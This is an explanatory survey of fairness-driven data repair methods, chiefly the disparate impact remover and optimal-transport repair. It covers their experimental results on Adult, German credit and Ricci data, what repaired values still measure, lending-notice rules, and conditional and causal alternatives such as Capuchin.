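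Joint repair has two complications that separate repair avoids. The matching depends on the features' units, so someone has to decide how many test points count as much as one year of experience. A person's repaired test score also depends on their other features, so a woman who originally scored higher than another woman may end up with a lower score.

The basic matching also covers only the people in the data. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo extend it to new applicants in *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*. Their method preserves a property called cyclical monotonicity, which replaces rank order when there are several features. Under this property, exchanging repaired values among members of a group cannot reduce the total squared distance between their original and repaired values.

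The extension has two steps. The first divides the space of possible features into regions, one for each person in the training data, and gives a new applicant $x$ the repaired values $\tilde{x}_i$ of the person with the highest

$$x \cdot \tilde{x}_i - \psi_i$$

The method chooses the numbers $\psi_i$ so that everyone in the training data keeps their own repaired values. The second step smooths the jumps at the borders between regions, so that a tiny difference between two applicants doesn't produce a large difference in their repaired features. The company doesn't have to solve the matching problem again for each applicant. But it still needs to know the applicant's group, and De-Diego and colleagues assume that the population hasn't changed.

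### Repairing features in sequence

Johndrow and Lum instead repair features one at a time, so they don't need to match whole profiles. They repair the first feature using each person's rank in their group. They repair each later feature using the person's rank among members of the same group who have the same repaired values for all earlier features.

Each repaired feature is then independent of the group and of all the features before it. Multiplying the probabilities together shows that the full set of features is independent of the group as well:

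$$p(\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_k \mid \text{group}) = p(\tilde{x}_1)\,p(\tilde{x}_2) \cdots p(\tilde{x}_k)$$

In the two-feature example, the first feature is already balanced and stays as it is. In group A, everyone who is high on the first feature is also high on the second, so they are all tied. The method breaks the ties at random, which gives each person an even chance of a high value on the second feature. The same happens in group B, so the rule requiring two high values would select a quarter of each group.

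A repaired feature keeps only the part of the original that the person's group and earlier repaired features can't predict. If test scores are repaired first and years of education second, the repaired education column measures whether someone has more education than others in their group with similar test scores. This makes later columns harder to interpret. The order also affects what each column measures, although any order produces independence in theory.

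In practice, the company has to estimate how each feature depends on the earlier ones, because few people will share the same group, age and criminal record. Johndrow and Lum apply their method to the Florida data on reoffending, repairing age, four counts of past offences and sex by race. They use the observed distribution of age within each racial group, then regression models for the counts. They repair the features with the most complicated distributions first, when there are fewer earlier features to take into account. If a regression model describes a group badly, some information about race will remain.

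### Optimal transport methods since 2025

Much of the recent work on joint repair concerns how to compute the barycentre. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) compares a gradient flow, which gradually moves a set of points towards the barycentre, with four methods based on neural networks. It also tests a version that repairs the features and labels together, which performed better on average than repairing the features alone. But repairing the labels changes people's recorded outcomes, which Feldman and colleagues deliberately left untouched, so it requires judging whether those outcomes are wrong.

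*Federated Calculation of the Free-Support Transportation Barycenter by Single-Loop Dual Decomposition* (2025) likewise replaces the groups' features and labels with their barycentre. Its method doesn't require data holders to pool their records, so it could suit hospitals or banks that can't share them.

A computed barycentre is only an approximation, and the quality of the approximation affects fairness. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) trained the same simple type of classifier on data repaired by different methods. Most of the methods improved fairness, but the results differed clearly between those that work directly with the observed points and those that use neural networks. A company can't assume that its repaired data have a distance of zero just because data repaired with the true barycentre would.

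Repairing a finished score avoids the problem of joint patterns because there is only one column. In *FairPOT*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) adjust only a chosen top share of the disadvantaged group's scores and leave the advantaged group's scores unchanged. They want the scores to rank people equally well across groups, not to equalise selection rates. But if the adjustment matched the top 20% of one group to the top 20% of the other, any cut-off within that range would also select equal shares. This could suit an employer that hires only a few of its applicants and has no need to change everyone else's scores.

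Other methods allow selection rates to differ because of features that the user considers legitimate, or "admissible". *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) describes OTClean, which uses optimal transport to enforce such a standard while changing the data as little as possible. In the version tested in *CausalPre*, the protected attribute and other inadmissible features must be unrelated to the label among people with the same admissible features. If a warehouse treats lifting strength as admissible, it can still hire more men than women, as long as men and women of equal strength have the same outcomes in the data. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* points out that existing methods assume the user has recorded every relevant feature and classified each one correctly. If the warehouse records strength badly, or wrongly treats height as admissible,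 the repaired data can meet the standard and still contain the bias the user wanted to remove.

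## What experiments found about selection ratios and accuracy

Experiments with the disparate impact remover have produced very different results. In 2015 experiments, repair raised the selection ratio above 0.8 on three data sets, with a small loss of accuracy on one and a severe loss on another. Two recent benchmarks found the method had little or no effect. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which columns researchers repaired and which ratio they calculated.

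### The 2015 experiments

Feldman and colleagues tested repair on three data sets. The Adult data contain census records for 48,842 people, labelled by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The protected attribute was sex. The German credit data describe 1,000 borrowers, labelled as good or bad risks. The protected attribute was age, split at 25 because earlier researchers had found the most discrimination at that age. The smallest data set covers the 118 firefighters in *Ricci*, with Black and Hispanic candidates combined into one group.

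The researchers made 21 versions of each data set: the original, ten with geometric repair and ten with combinatorial repair, at levels from 0.1 to 1. For the income and credit data, they trained a linear support vector machine on each version and calculated the selection ratio from its predictions for people not in the training data. For the firefighters, they applied the 70% pass mark to the repaired scores.

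They measured the cost of repair with a quantity they call utility:

$$\text{utility} = 1 - \frac{e_{\text{yes}} + e_{\text{no}}}{2}$$

Here $e_{\text{yes}}$ is the classifier's error rate among people with positive labels, and $e_{\text{no}}$ is the rate among people with negative labels. The fraction is a balanced error rate for guessing labels instead of groups. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer has a utility of 50%, even when that answer is correct for most people. Its ordinary accuracy can be much higher. About 76% of the people in the Adult data earned $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time.

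All three data sets started with a selection ratio below 0.8, and repair raised it above that level. On the Adult data, full repair lowered utility only from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, utility fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. A lender that approved everyone would also have a utility of 50%, with a ratio of 1 and, because 70% of the borrowers were good risks, an accuracy of 70%. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the labels caused this drop, because other fairness methods lost accuracy similarly on these data.

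Utility started at 100% for the firefighters because their labels came from their original scores. In the full data, 41 of 68 white candidates and 15 of 50 non-white candidates passed, a selection ratio of 0.50. If repair let half of each group pass, 7 white candidates would lose a pass, 10 non-white candidates would gain one, and utility would fall to about 86%.

Geometric and combinatorial repair performed about equally well. Repairing the Adult data for sex and race together reduced utility about as much as the more damaging of the two separate repairs, so the losses were not additive. But the ratio in that test was an average for white women, non-white men and non-white women, each compared with white men, so an average of 0.8 could include one group at 0.6.

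The fall from 74% to 72% also excludes the loss from dropping columns of unordered categories, such as occupation, before the repair. The classifier that scored 74% already lacked those columns, so a company that normally used them would lose their information as well.

The same experiments tested the certificate. When the balanced error rate for predicting someone's group was above the threshold, the selection ratio was nearly always above 0.8, and the few exceptions were very close to it. With a naive Bayes classifier, however, several versions of the Adult data had a balanced error rate of 0.5 but different selection ratios. Feldman and colleagues explain that the two numbers come from different predictions, so the ratio can keep improving after the error rate has reached its maximum. But if no classifier could predict sex better than a coin toss, every classifier would select men and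 women at equal rates. Unless the differences were due to chance, the classifier that predicted sex must have failed to use information that the income classifier used.

Feldman and colleagues also reported that repair was more accurate than three earlier fairness methods at any given level of fairness. The comparison favoured repair because they had 63 combinations of data version and classifier to choose from, while each earlier method appeared at a single setting. Their classifiers also gave positive and negative labels equal weight, which probably explains some of the advantage, since even without repair their logistic regression was much fairer and more accurate than the one in the study that supplied the comparison figures.

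### Repairing only the test data

*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* describes a different experiment on 29,825 of the Adult records. Del Barrio and colleagues used five numerical columns: age, education level, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) on 27,325 unrepaired records. Then they repaired the features of the other 2,500 records and applied the same classifiers to them.

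| Repair of the test features | Logistic regression: ratio | Logistic regression: error | Random forest: ratio | Random forest: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 20.6% | 0.48 | 16.8% |
| Each feature separately | 0.94 | 21.3% | 1.09 | 21.5% |
| Jointly, one new profile per person | 0.94 | 21.8% | 1.10 | 22.7% |
| Jointly, with weighted copies | 1.00 | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% |

Repairing each feature separately, as in the 2015 method, brought selection rates close to equal. The logistic regression's ratio was 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.04, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. Weighted copies guarantee the ratios of exactly 1 in the last row, so those ratios are not really an experimental finding.

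Repair reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point for the logistic regression but by almost five for the random forest. Predicting a low income for everyone would have an error rate of about 24% on these data, so the forest lost more than half of its advantage over that trivial rule. A random forest can learn cut-offs that suit the exact values in its training data, and repaired values may fall on the wrong side of them. Retraining on repaired data might recover some of the loss, but del Barrio and colleagues did not try it.

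The experiments also compared geometric repair with random repair, in which each person either receives their fully repaired values or keeps the originals. For the logistic regression, random repair needed a level of 0.3 to bring the confidence interval for the ratio up to 0.8, and the error rate was 20.7%. Geometric repair needed a level of 0.55 and had an error rate of 21.4%. In this case, the partial geometric repair reduced accuracy more than full joint repair with weighted copies, which had an error rate of 20.8%.

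With the random forest, both methods needed a repair level of 0.5, and the error rate was 19.3% for random repair and 20.8% for geometric repair. A weighted average of the error rates with no repair and full repair predicts random repair's error rate almost exactly for the logistic regression. For the random forest, it gives 18.6%, slightly below the observed 19.3%.

### A limit on the lost accuracy

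The limit that del Barrio and colleagues proved on the accuracy that repair can cost is

$$\text{added error} \le 2\sqrt{2}\,K\sqrt{\sum_g w_g\, W_2^2(\mu_g, \nu)}$$

The square root measures how far repair moves the groups' distributions $\mu_g$ to reach the common distribution $\nu$, weighted by the groups' shares $w_g$. $K$ is the most that moving someone's features by one unit can change their chance of a positive label. The comparison is with the best classifier that can use both the original features and each person's group.

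The proof applies that classifier's rule to the repaired features. A decision changes only if repair moves someone's chance of a positive label across 50%. Suppose a person has a 53% chance, but their repaired features correspond to 49%. The rule now rejects them, and its probability of being right falls from 53% to 47%. This six-point loss is less than twice the four-point change in the chance. Whenever a decision changes, the loss is likewise less than twice the change in the chance.

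The limit is usually too loose to predict the actual loss. If repair changes everyone's test score by five points, and each point changes the chance of a positive label by at most one percentage point, the limit is about 14 percentage points.

The result also needs a condition that the paper does not state. The limit holds if people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label in both groups, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose men and women have identical test scores, but past managers hired every man and no women. Repair changes no scores, so the limit is zero. Yet a classifier that knows each applicant's sex can predict every label, while one that sees only the scores is wrong about half the time if the groups are equally large. The proof fails to account for this because its rule still uses the group after repair.

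It also doesn't cover labels that jump at a cut-off. In the *Ricci* data, firefighters' labels changed from negative to positive at 70%, so no finite value of $K$ would work.

### Tuning and small test sets

Three of the method's five inventors worked on a larger comparison of fairness methods (Friedler and others, 2019). They found that fairness and accuracy varied a lot with how they divided the data into training and test sets. In *FairPrep* (2019), Schelter, He and colleagues examined the code and argued that flaws in the experiments might explain much of this variation.

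The comparison used results on the test data to choose settings for the fairness methods, which makes those results look better than they would on new people. It left the ordinary classifiers at their default settings and did not put numerical features on a common scale. It also deleted every record with a missing value.

Schelter and colleagues ran the remover at repair levels of 0.5 and 1 on the German credit data, with sex as the protected attribute. They used logistic regression and decision trees, and repeated the experiments with 16 random seeds. With both types of classifier, accuracy was often higher and the selection ratio varied less when they tuned the classifier's settings on the training data.

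An experiment on the *Ricci* data compared scaled and unscaled features. Without scaling, logistic regression often had an accuracy below 50%, with or without a fairness method, while decision trees were unaffected. A bad result for repair in such an experiment could therefore be due to the lack of scaling rather than to repair.

The *Ricci* data are also too small for precise ratios. Schelter and colleagues kept 20% of the records for testing, or about 24 firefighters. Suppose 14 of them are white and 8 of those pass. If 4 of the other 10 pass, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. If one more passes, the ratio rises to 0.875 and the classifier meets the rule.

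In the Adult data, filling in missing values instead of deleting incomplete records did not significantly change the selection ratios. Deletion could in principle have distorted a comparison by race, because non-white people were four times as likely as white people to have no country of birth recorded.

Feldman and colleagues avoided some of these problems in 2015. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and tuned their logistic regression and support vector machine by cross-validation, which tests each setting on parts of the training data. However, they describe only one split of each data set into training and test data, so their results don't show how much the ratios would vary across splits.

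### Labels and predictions

Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, present a benchmark also called FairPrep. They report that the disparate impact remover left the selection ratio unchanged on all three data sets in their table: 0.360 for Adult, 0.788 for COMPAS and 0.897 for German credit. They conclude that the remover's changes are not enough to correct "entrenched disparities".

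But the table contains no predictions, and these ratios come from the labels, which repair never changes. In the Adult data, about 11% of women and 30% of men earned more than $50,000, so the ratio is 0.360 with or without repair.

In the same table, reweighing has a perfect ratio of 1.000 on every data set. This result is guaranteed before anyone trains a classifier, because the calculation weights each person's label by their training weight, and reweighing chooses those weights to make this ratio 1.

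One measure in the table, "consistency", could have revealed an effect of repair. It measures the extent to which people with similar features have the same label. Repair changes which people have similar features, so it would probably change consistency at least slightly, but consistency stayed the same to three decimal places on all three data sets. Perhaps the calculation used the original features. Or the repair may have barely changed the features, which could happen if most columns contained only yes-or-no values, because the 2015 formula leaves those essentially unchanged.

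Oldfield and colleagues' software can also train a classifier and calculate the ratio from its predictions at 99 cut-offs. It edits the whole data set before splitting off the test data, so it would repair the test features too. But the paper reports classifier results only for reweighing on the Adult data, so they provide no evidence about how repair affects selection rates.

The confusion comes from Feldman and colleagues' 2015 definition, which uses a data set's recorded outcomes. Taken literally, the definition implies that no repair could remove disparate impact if it left those outcomes unchanged. But their certification problem is about classifiers that someone might train on the features, and their experiments calculate the ratio from predictions.

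*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* repeats the definition based on labels and then incorrectly states that the remover modifies "the input data labels". The remover edits feature values, as the AIF360 documentation says. It would have to modify labels to change the ratio as the paper defines it.

### A 2026 benchmark with little effect

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) measured predictions. They focused mainly on synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate a real data set. Random noise protects privacy by limiting how much any one person's record can influence the result. The benchmark covers four data sets and three types of classifier, with 20 random seeds for each experiment.

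On synthetic data, the remover's results largely overlapped with those of an ordinary classifier trained on the original data. In some cases, both fairness and accuracy were slightly worse with the remover, though noise in the synthetic data could also cause that.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi blame unmet preprocessing assumptions. They prepared the data the same way for every method, which made the comparison uniform but suited the remover badly. Del Barrio and colleagues had repaired five numerical columns of the Adult data. Angelozzi and Arcolezi dropped two of them, capital gains and capital losses. They also dropped the numerical education column, keeping the version with named categories. They grouped ages into five-year bins and working hours into 20-hour bins, which created many tied values.

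They then converted categories to integers, which repair treats as quantities. Suppose 0 means divorced, 1 means married and 2 means widowed. If women at some rank are divorced and men at the same rank are widowed, full repair records all of them as married. This destroys useful information without reliably hiding anyone's sex.

The better of two methods that adjusted a classifier's decisions after training beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8% of 11,088 comparisons, on a score that weighted predictive performance and fairness equally. This result supports intervening after training, at least on synthetic data. It is weaker evidence against the remover in particular, because the researchers did not prepare the columns as the remover requires.

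### Why the results differ

The studies also treated the test data differently:

| Study | Features used in training | Features used in testing | Ratio or gap calculated from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | Repaired | Apparently repaired | Predictions |
| Del Barrio and colleagues | Original | Repaired | Predictions |
| Schelter and colleagues | Repaired | Not stated clearly | Predictions |
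| Oldfield and colleagues | No results for repair | No results for repair | Labels |
| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | Repaired | Probably original | Predictions |

Feldman and colleagues made repaired versions of whole data sets, which suggests that they repaired the test features too. Schelter and colleagues' software repeats its data transformations on the test data, but they don't say whether the repair is one of them. Angelozzi and Arcolezi define pre-processing as changing the training data. They evaluate every classifier on real test records and don't mention repairing them.

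This difference could determine the result, because giving a classifier original values can undo the effect of training it on repaired ones. Del Barrio and colleagues found that repairing only the test data can be enough to close the gap.

Training on repaired data can still change a classifier's predictions on unrepaired test data, because the classifier may weight the columns differently. It might rely less on a column that had mainly helped it distinguish men from women. But the new weights may not narrow the gap.

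The classifiers' settings may also have improved repair's results in the 2015 experiments. Feldman and colleagues gave the two labels equal total weight, although only 24% of the people in the Adult data had high incomes. With that weighting, the best classifier selects everyone whose chance of a high income is above 24%, so it selects many more people than an ordinary classifier, which uses a threshold of 50%. When repair leaves small differences between groups, selecting more people usually brings the selection ratio closer to 1, so the same repair could look less successful with an ordinary classifier.

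The result also depends on the data. In Goethals and colleagues' experiments, the same AIF360 code narrowed the gap in predictions on US income data but widened it on Dutch census data. None of these studies varied the choice of columns and the treatment of the test data separately on the same records, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributes to the disagreement.

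## What a repaired value still measures

After full repair, a column of incomes still looks like a column of incomes, but each number now records something else: the person's rank within their own group, written in dollars. Looking up the repaired value in the common distribution gives that rank back:

$$F_A(\bar y) = F_x(y)$$

In the invented SAT data, a repaired score of 625 means that the person scored two standard deviations above the average for their sex. Nobody can work out the original score without knowing the person's sex. A partly repaired value is even harder to interpret.

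### Test scores, hours, debt and age

A test score usually loses the least meaning when repaired, because its units are arbitrary and many tests already report percentiles. Some scores, though, refer to a fixed standard. A fire service might set a pass mark of 70% because anyone below it knows too little to lead a crew safely, but a repaired 70 no longer shows that the candidate answered 70% of the questions correctly.

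Hours worked are a physical quantity. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, report that women in the Adult census data worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. Full repair would give both sexes an average of 39.4. If it did so by subtracting three hours from every man's value and adding three to every woman's, a man and a woman who both work 40 hours would appear in the data as 37 and 43, and a model that predicts pay from repaired hours would predict more for the woman. Žliobaitė and colleagues call this kind of result reverse discrimination, because men would get less than women for the same working time. Because about two thirds of the people in the data are men, the repair would also lower the overall average from 40.4 hours to 39.4, although nobody has worked less.

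Suppose a woman owes $10,000, and a man whose debt ranks as high among men as hers does among women owes $20,000. Full repair records $15,000 for both. The repaired figure may help a lender predict who will default, but the lender needs to know what she actually owes to tell whether she can afford another $200 a month.

Repair also breaks the arithmetic relationships between columns. Suppose the same woman earns $40,000, so her debt is 25% of her income. The man at her rank on income earns $60,000, and the man at her rank on the debt ratio has a ratio of 45%. Her repaired income is $50,000 and her repaired ratio is 35%, but her repaired debt of $15,000 is only 30% of $50,000. If the lender instead calculated the ratio from the repaired debt and income, its distribution might differ between men and women, because Feldman and colleagues repair each column separately.

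Some legal thresholds depend on age. If female applicants are four years older than male ones on average, repair by sex might add two years to every man's age and subtract two from every woman's. A 17-year-old boy would then be recorded as 19, old enough to sign a loan contract, and a 19-year-old woman would be recorded as 17. Someone who defends the repair has to treat age as a distorted measure of something else, such as financial stability, because the original column already recorded people's ages correctly.

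Repair removes the comparison between groups in all four columns. Repaired ages can't show whether a particular man is older than a particular woman, only which of them is older relative to their own sex.

A repaired value also depends on the people in the other group. In the ten-applicant example, the middle applicant in group A has an original score of 70 and a repaired score of 65. If the middle applicant in group B had scored 80 instead of 60, both would have a repaired score of 75, even though the group A applicant hadn't changed. Repaired values therefore fail the standard of test–retest reliability, which Jacobs and Wallach (2019) discuss in *Measurement and Fairness* and which requires a repeated measurement to give the same result if the thing measured hasn't changed. Stored quantiles keep the values stable, but each value is then a rank in a past population.

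### Explaining a decision to the applicant

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants. The men earn $70,000 on average and the women $30,000, with the same spread, so full repair subtracts $20,000 from each man's income and adds $20,000 to each woman's. A man who earns $60,000 has a repaired income of $40,000. If the lender refuses him and tells him that his income was $40,000, he will think it has made a mistake.

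The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require an American lender that refuses credit to state the specific, principal reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that failing to reach a qualifying score is an insufficient explanation. Under the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

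The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average score of all applicants and lists the factors with the largest shortfalls. The man's actual income is $10,000 above the average, but his repaired income is $10,000 below it, so the lender might well list income as a principal reason.

The commentary doesn't deal with repaired data, so it is unclear whether "income" would be an accurate reason to give. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, and may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence", so it could argue that "income" is enough. But the factor it scored was the applicant's income relative to other men's. A notice that explained this would also tell him that the lender had used his sex, which Regulation B generally forbids.

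In a circular on AI and complex credit models, the CFPB told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons were not the specific and accurate ones. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes to the regulation, and that duty is not among them. Two organisations sued over those changes in October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

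A more useful explanation would convert the repaired cut-off back into original income. If the lender requires a repaired income of $50,000, it could tell the man that he needed an original income of $70,000. He would then know what to aim for, but he might also learn that a woman needed only $30,000.

Software for explaining classifiers can hide this. SHAP, a common method, divides a prediction among the classifier's inputs. Sex isn't an input to the lender's classifier, so SHAP would attribute the refusal to repaired income and none of it to sex, even though a woman with the same salary would have got the loan. To see the effect of sex, the lender would have to analyse the repair and the classifier together.

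In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) define a related problem, induced discrimination, as a change in the causal influence of features associated with a protected attribute. An earlier workshop version, *Towards Explainable and Fair Supervised Learning*, used SHAP among other measures and found that leading fairness methods can inadvertently cause such changes. By this standard, a repair that makes an extra dollar count more in one group than in the other would need justification.

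### Do equal values mean the same thing in both groups?

The best justification for repair would be evidence that the original feature means different things in different groups. If $60,000 or a score of 60 means the same for everyone, repair replaces a correct comparison with a wrong one. Psychologists who study tests have developed two ways to check whether the meaning differs.

One is measurement invariance. A test is invariant if people with the same level of a trait $T$ have the same chance of each score $Y$, whatever their group $x$:

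$$\Pr(Y \le y \mid T = t,\, x) = \Pr(Y \le y \mid T = t)$$

When this holds, a gap in scores comes from a gap in the trait. A test that takes ten points off everyone in group B, whatever their skill, does not meet this condition.

Nobody can directly observe the trait a test is meant to measure, so researchers often compare questions within the test. They take people from both groups with the same total score and check whether they answer a particular question correctly equally often. If one group does much worse on a question that mentions sailing, the question may be measuring familiarity with boats. Researchers can use this check to find a few biased questions in an otherwise fair test. If every question puts the same group at the same disadvantage, the total scores are biased too, so no question stands out.

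The other check, differential prediction, asks whether people with the same score go on to perform equally well. Researchers fit an equation such as

$$P = a + bY + cG + d\,(Y \times G)$$

where $P$ is later performance and $G$ is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. If $c$ and $d$ are both zero, one equation works for both groups. Otherwise, an employer that uses a single equation will over-predict one group's performance (its members do worse than expected) or under-predict it.

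American studies have usually found that admissions and employment tests slightly over-predict the performance of Black and Hispanic test takers and slightly under-predict women's college grades. Some evidence suggests that the GATB also over-predicted the performance of Black workers. The usual finding for race is a problem for supporters of full repair, because full repair raises the lower-scoring group's scores as if its members would outperform others with the same original score.

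But over-prediction can occur even if the test measures everyone's skill in the same way. Suppose a score is true skill plus luck, both following bell curves, and skill accounts for a share $r$ of the variation in scores within each group. The best estimate of someone's skill is then

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid y, x] = r\,y + (1 - r)\,\mu_x$$

where $\mu_x$ is the group's average score. Let $r$ be 0.8, and let the averages be 70 in group A and 60 in group B. Among people who score 65, the expected skill is 66 in group A and 64 in group B, because a 65 is more likely to be a lucky result in group B. A single equation therefore over-predicts group B's performance.

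This effect can also conceal real bias. If the test understated everyone's skill in group B by two points, the expected skill at a score of 65 would be 66 in both groups. The employer would find no differential prediction and might conclude that the test was fair.

If supervisors underrate women in performance ratings, a test biased against women in the same way will appear to predict their performance accurately. Comparing test scores with performance also leaves out the people the employer rejected.

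### Testing a feature before repairing it

An employer repairing a skills test should first state what the test is meant to measure and choose an outside measure of that skill, such as the output of people doing identical work. It then needs scores and output for enough people in both groups, preferably including some with low scores. Suppose it fits the equation above and finds that each point on the test predicts 0.5 more units of output ($b = 0.5$), and that at any given score, people in group B produce two more units than people in group A ($c = 2$, $d = 0$). Ignoring luck, the test understates group B's skill by $c/b = 4$ points. In the ten-applicant example, where the gap between groups is ten points, a repair level of 0.4 would correct this. If $d$ were not zero, a point would predict a larger difference in output in one group than in the other, and shifting all of a group's scores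 by the same amount would not be enough.

Jacobs and Wallach recommend similar checks for any system that measures something unobservable. They borrow the idea of predictive validity from the social sciences. A measurement has predictive validity if it predicts relevant facts that did not go into it. Their best example comes from research by Obermeyer and colleagues on health programmes that offer extra care to patients with the greatest needs. The software ranked patients by predicted medical costs. Only 18% of the patients it identified were Black, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients with the same needs.

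Equal costs therefore didn't mean equal needs, so the unrepaired cost column was a poor measure of need. Full repair by race would improve on it by selecting the same share of Black and white patients. But Jacobs and Wallach note that one might expect Black patients to have greater needs on average, given the large racial disparities in health. Equal shares could still leave out many of them. Ranking patients by a direct measure of health would avoid guessing how needs differ between the groups.

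Self-reported height shows the opposite error. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study which found that both men and women exaggerate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more. Suppose that men add two centimetres on average and women one, and the reported gap is 14 centimetres. Measurement error accounts for one centimetre of that gap, but full repair would remove all 14.

Jacobs and Wallach also stress that validity is a matter of degree. A study of this kind can support a given amount of correction for one use, but it can't show that a column is valid for every future use.

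### Repairing only the unexplained part of a gap

Sometimes another variable explains the gap. Suppose five women and five men apply for loans. Four of the women are care workers, and four of the men are engineers. Among both the women and the men, care workers earn $30,000 on average and engineers $50,000. The table gives the applicants' pay in thousands of dollars.

| Rank within sex | Women: job and pay | Men: job and pay | Repaired pay for both |
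|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Care, 28 | Care, 30 | 29 |
| Fourth | Care, 29 | Engineering, 48 | 38.5 |
| Middle | Care, 31 | Engineering, 49 | 40 |
| Second | Care, 32 | Engineering, 51 | 41.5 |
| Highest | Engineering, 50 | Engineering, 52 | 51 |

Full repair removes the overall gap of $12,000 but creates a gap of $8,250 within each job. The repaired incomes of the female care workers average $37,250, while the male care worker's is $29,000. The female engineer's is $51,000, and the male engineers average $42,750. If the lender requires a repaired income of $35,000, three of the four women in care work get loans. The man in care work doesn't, although one of those three women actually earns less than he does.

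Conditional repair, which repairs pay separately within each job, avoids this. In a larger population with the same pattern, it would change almost nothing, because men and women in the same job already have similar pay. The overall gap would therefore remain. With a cut-off of $40,000, the lender would select 80% of men and 20% of women. That ratio of 0.25 is too low for the four-fifths rule, so a company that needs to satisfy the rule can't rely on conditional repair.

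Žliobaitė and colleagues show how to calculate the part of a gap that another variable explains. In one example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a university. Medicine gets 800 of the women and 200 of the men, and computer science gets the rest. Medicine accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, and computer science accepts 35% and 45%. Overall, 19% of women and 41% of men get in, a gap of 22 percentage points.

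To find the explained part, they give everyone in a programme the same acceptance rate, the average of the men's and women's rates: 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The explained gap is then

$$(0.2 - 0.8) \times 0.20 + (0.8 - 0.2) \times 0.40 = 0.12$$

The other 10 points are what they call bad discrimination. They don't use each programme's actual acceptance rate because medicine's is only 17%, partly due to bias against women, who make up most of its applicants. Using that rate would turn the bias against women into a bias against everyone who applies to medicine.

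Their methods remove the unexplained part by switching some labels near the borderline, or by deleting some borderline records and duplicating others. They don't edit the features, so a value of 40 hours still means 40 hours. The same researchers returned to the subject in a journal article, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Zliobaite and Calders, 2013).

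In *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten apply the idea to features. They repair differences between the sexes in age and working hours, separately for people with and without a college education. They regard differences in education between groups as a problem in society that data repair should not correct. They claim that removing the differences within each education level is sufficient for equal selection rates, but this is true only if the groups have the same mix of education levels or if one compares rates within each level. Otherwise, as with the loan applicants, a population can have no gap within either job and a very large one overall.

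Someone then has to decide which explanations are acceptable. In Žliobaitė and colleagues' analysis of the Adult data, the "relationship" column explains much of the difference in income between the sexes, but mainly because many people's sex can be inferred from it. Working hours are a more plausible explanation. Job type is plausible too, unless employers steered women into care work, in which case conditioning on it would hide the discrimination. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the decision to the law or to experts in the field.

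### Causal repair

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) show in *Capuchin* that neither overall rates nor rates within each category are always a reliable guide. Their first invented college admits 32% of men and 32% of women, so anyone who looked only at the overall rates would see nothing to repair. But department A admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female ones, and department B does the reverse. Both departments choose people by their hobbies, which differ by sex.

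Their second college admits people purely on qualifications, and half of each sex qualifies. Department A admits 80% of its female applicants and all of its male applicants, while department B admits 20% of women and 44% of men. Both departments appear to favour men because applicants choose a department partly according to their qualifications, and men and women do so differently. Adjusting for department would therefore try to correct a bias that doesn't exist.

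Salimi and colleagues therefore define fairness in terms of causes. As with OTClean, the user lists the admissible features. A decision is justifiably fair if changing someone's sex would not change it when those features, and any others one chooses to add, are held fixed. Checking this directly requires a causal model, but they prove that a condition like OTClean's is enough. If the labels are unrelated to the inadmissible features once the admissible ones are fixed, any classifier that reproduces the labels well is justifiably fair.

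Capuchin enforces this condition by adding and deleting as few records as possible. One small example can be read as admissions to a single department, which admitted three of the five applicants who play chess and both of the applicants who don't. Capuchin deletes one admitted applicant from each group and adds a rejected applicant who doesn't play chess. In the repaired data, the department admitted two of four chess players and one of two others, so playing chess no longer predicts admission. On the Adult data, Capuchin's most flexible version removed almost half of the measured discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1%.

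In *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, Zhang, Wu and Wu use a full causal graph instead. They measure the effect of the protected attribute along particular paths in the graph and remove the discriminatory effects before training a classifier. The graph allows finer distinctions than a list of admissible features, but the company has to know which features cause which.

A company can explain its decisions more easily with Capuchin than with the disparate impact remover. Some of the records Capuchin adds describe people who don't exist, but the income column still measures income. A lender can therefore score a new applicant's actual salary without asking for their sex, and can name that salary as a reason for refusing the loan.
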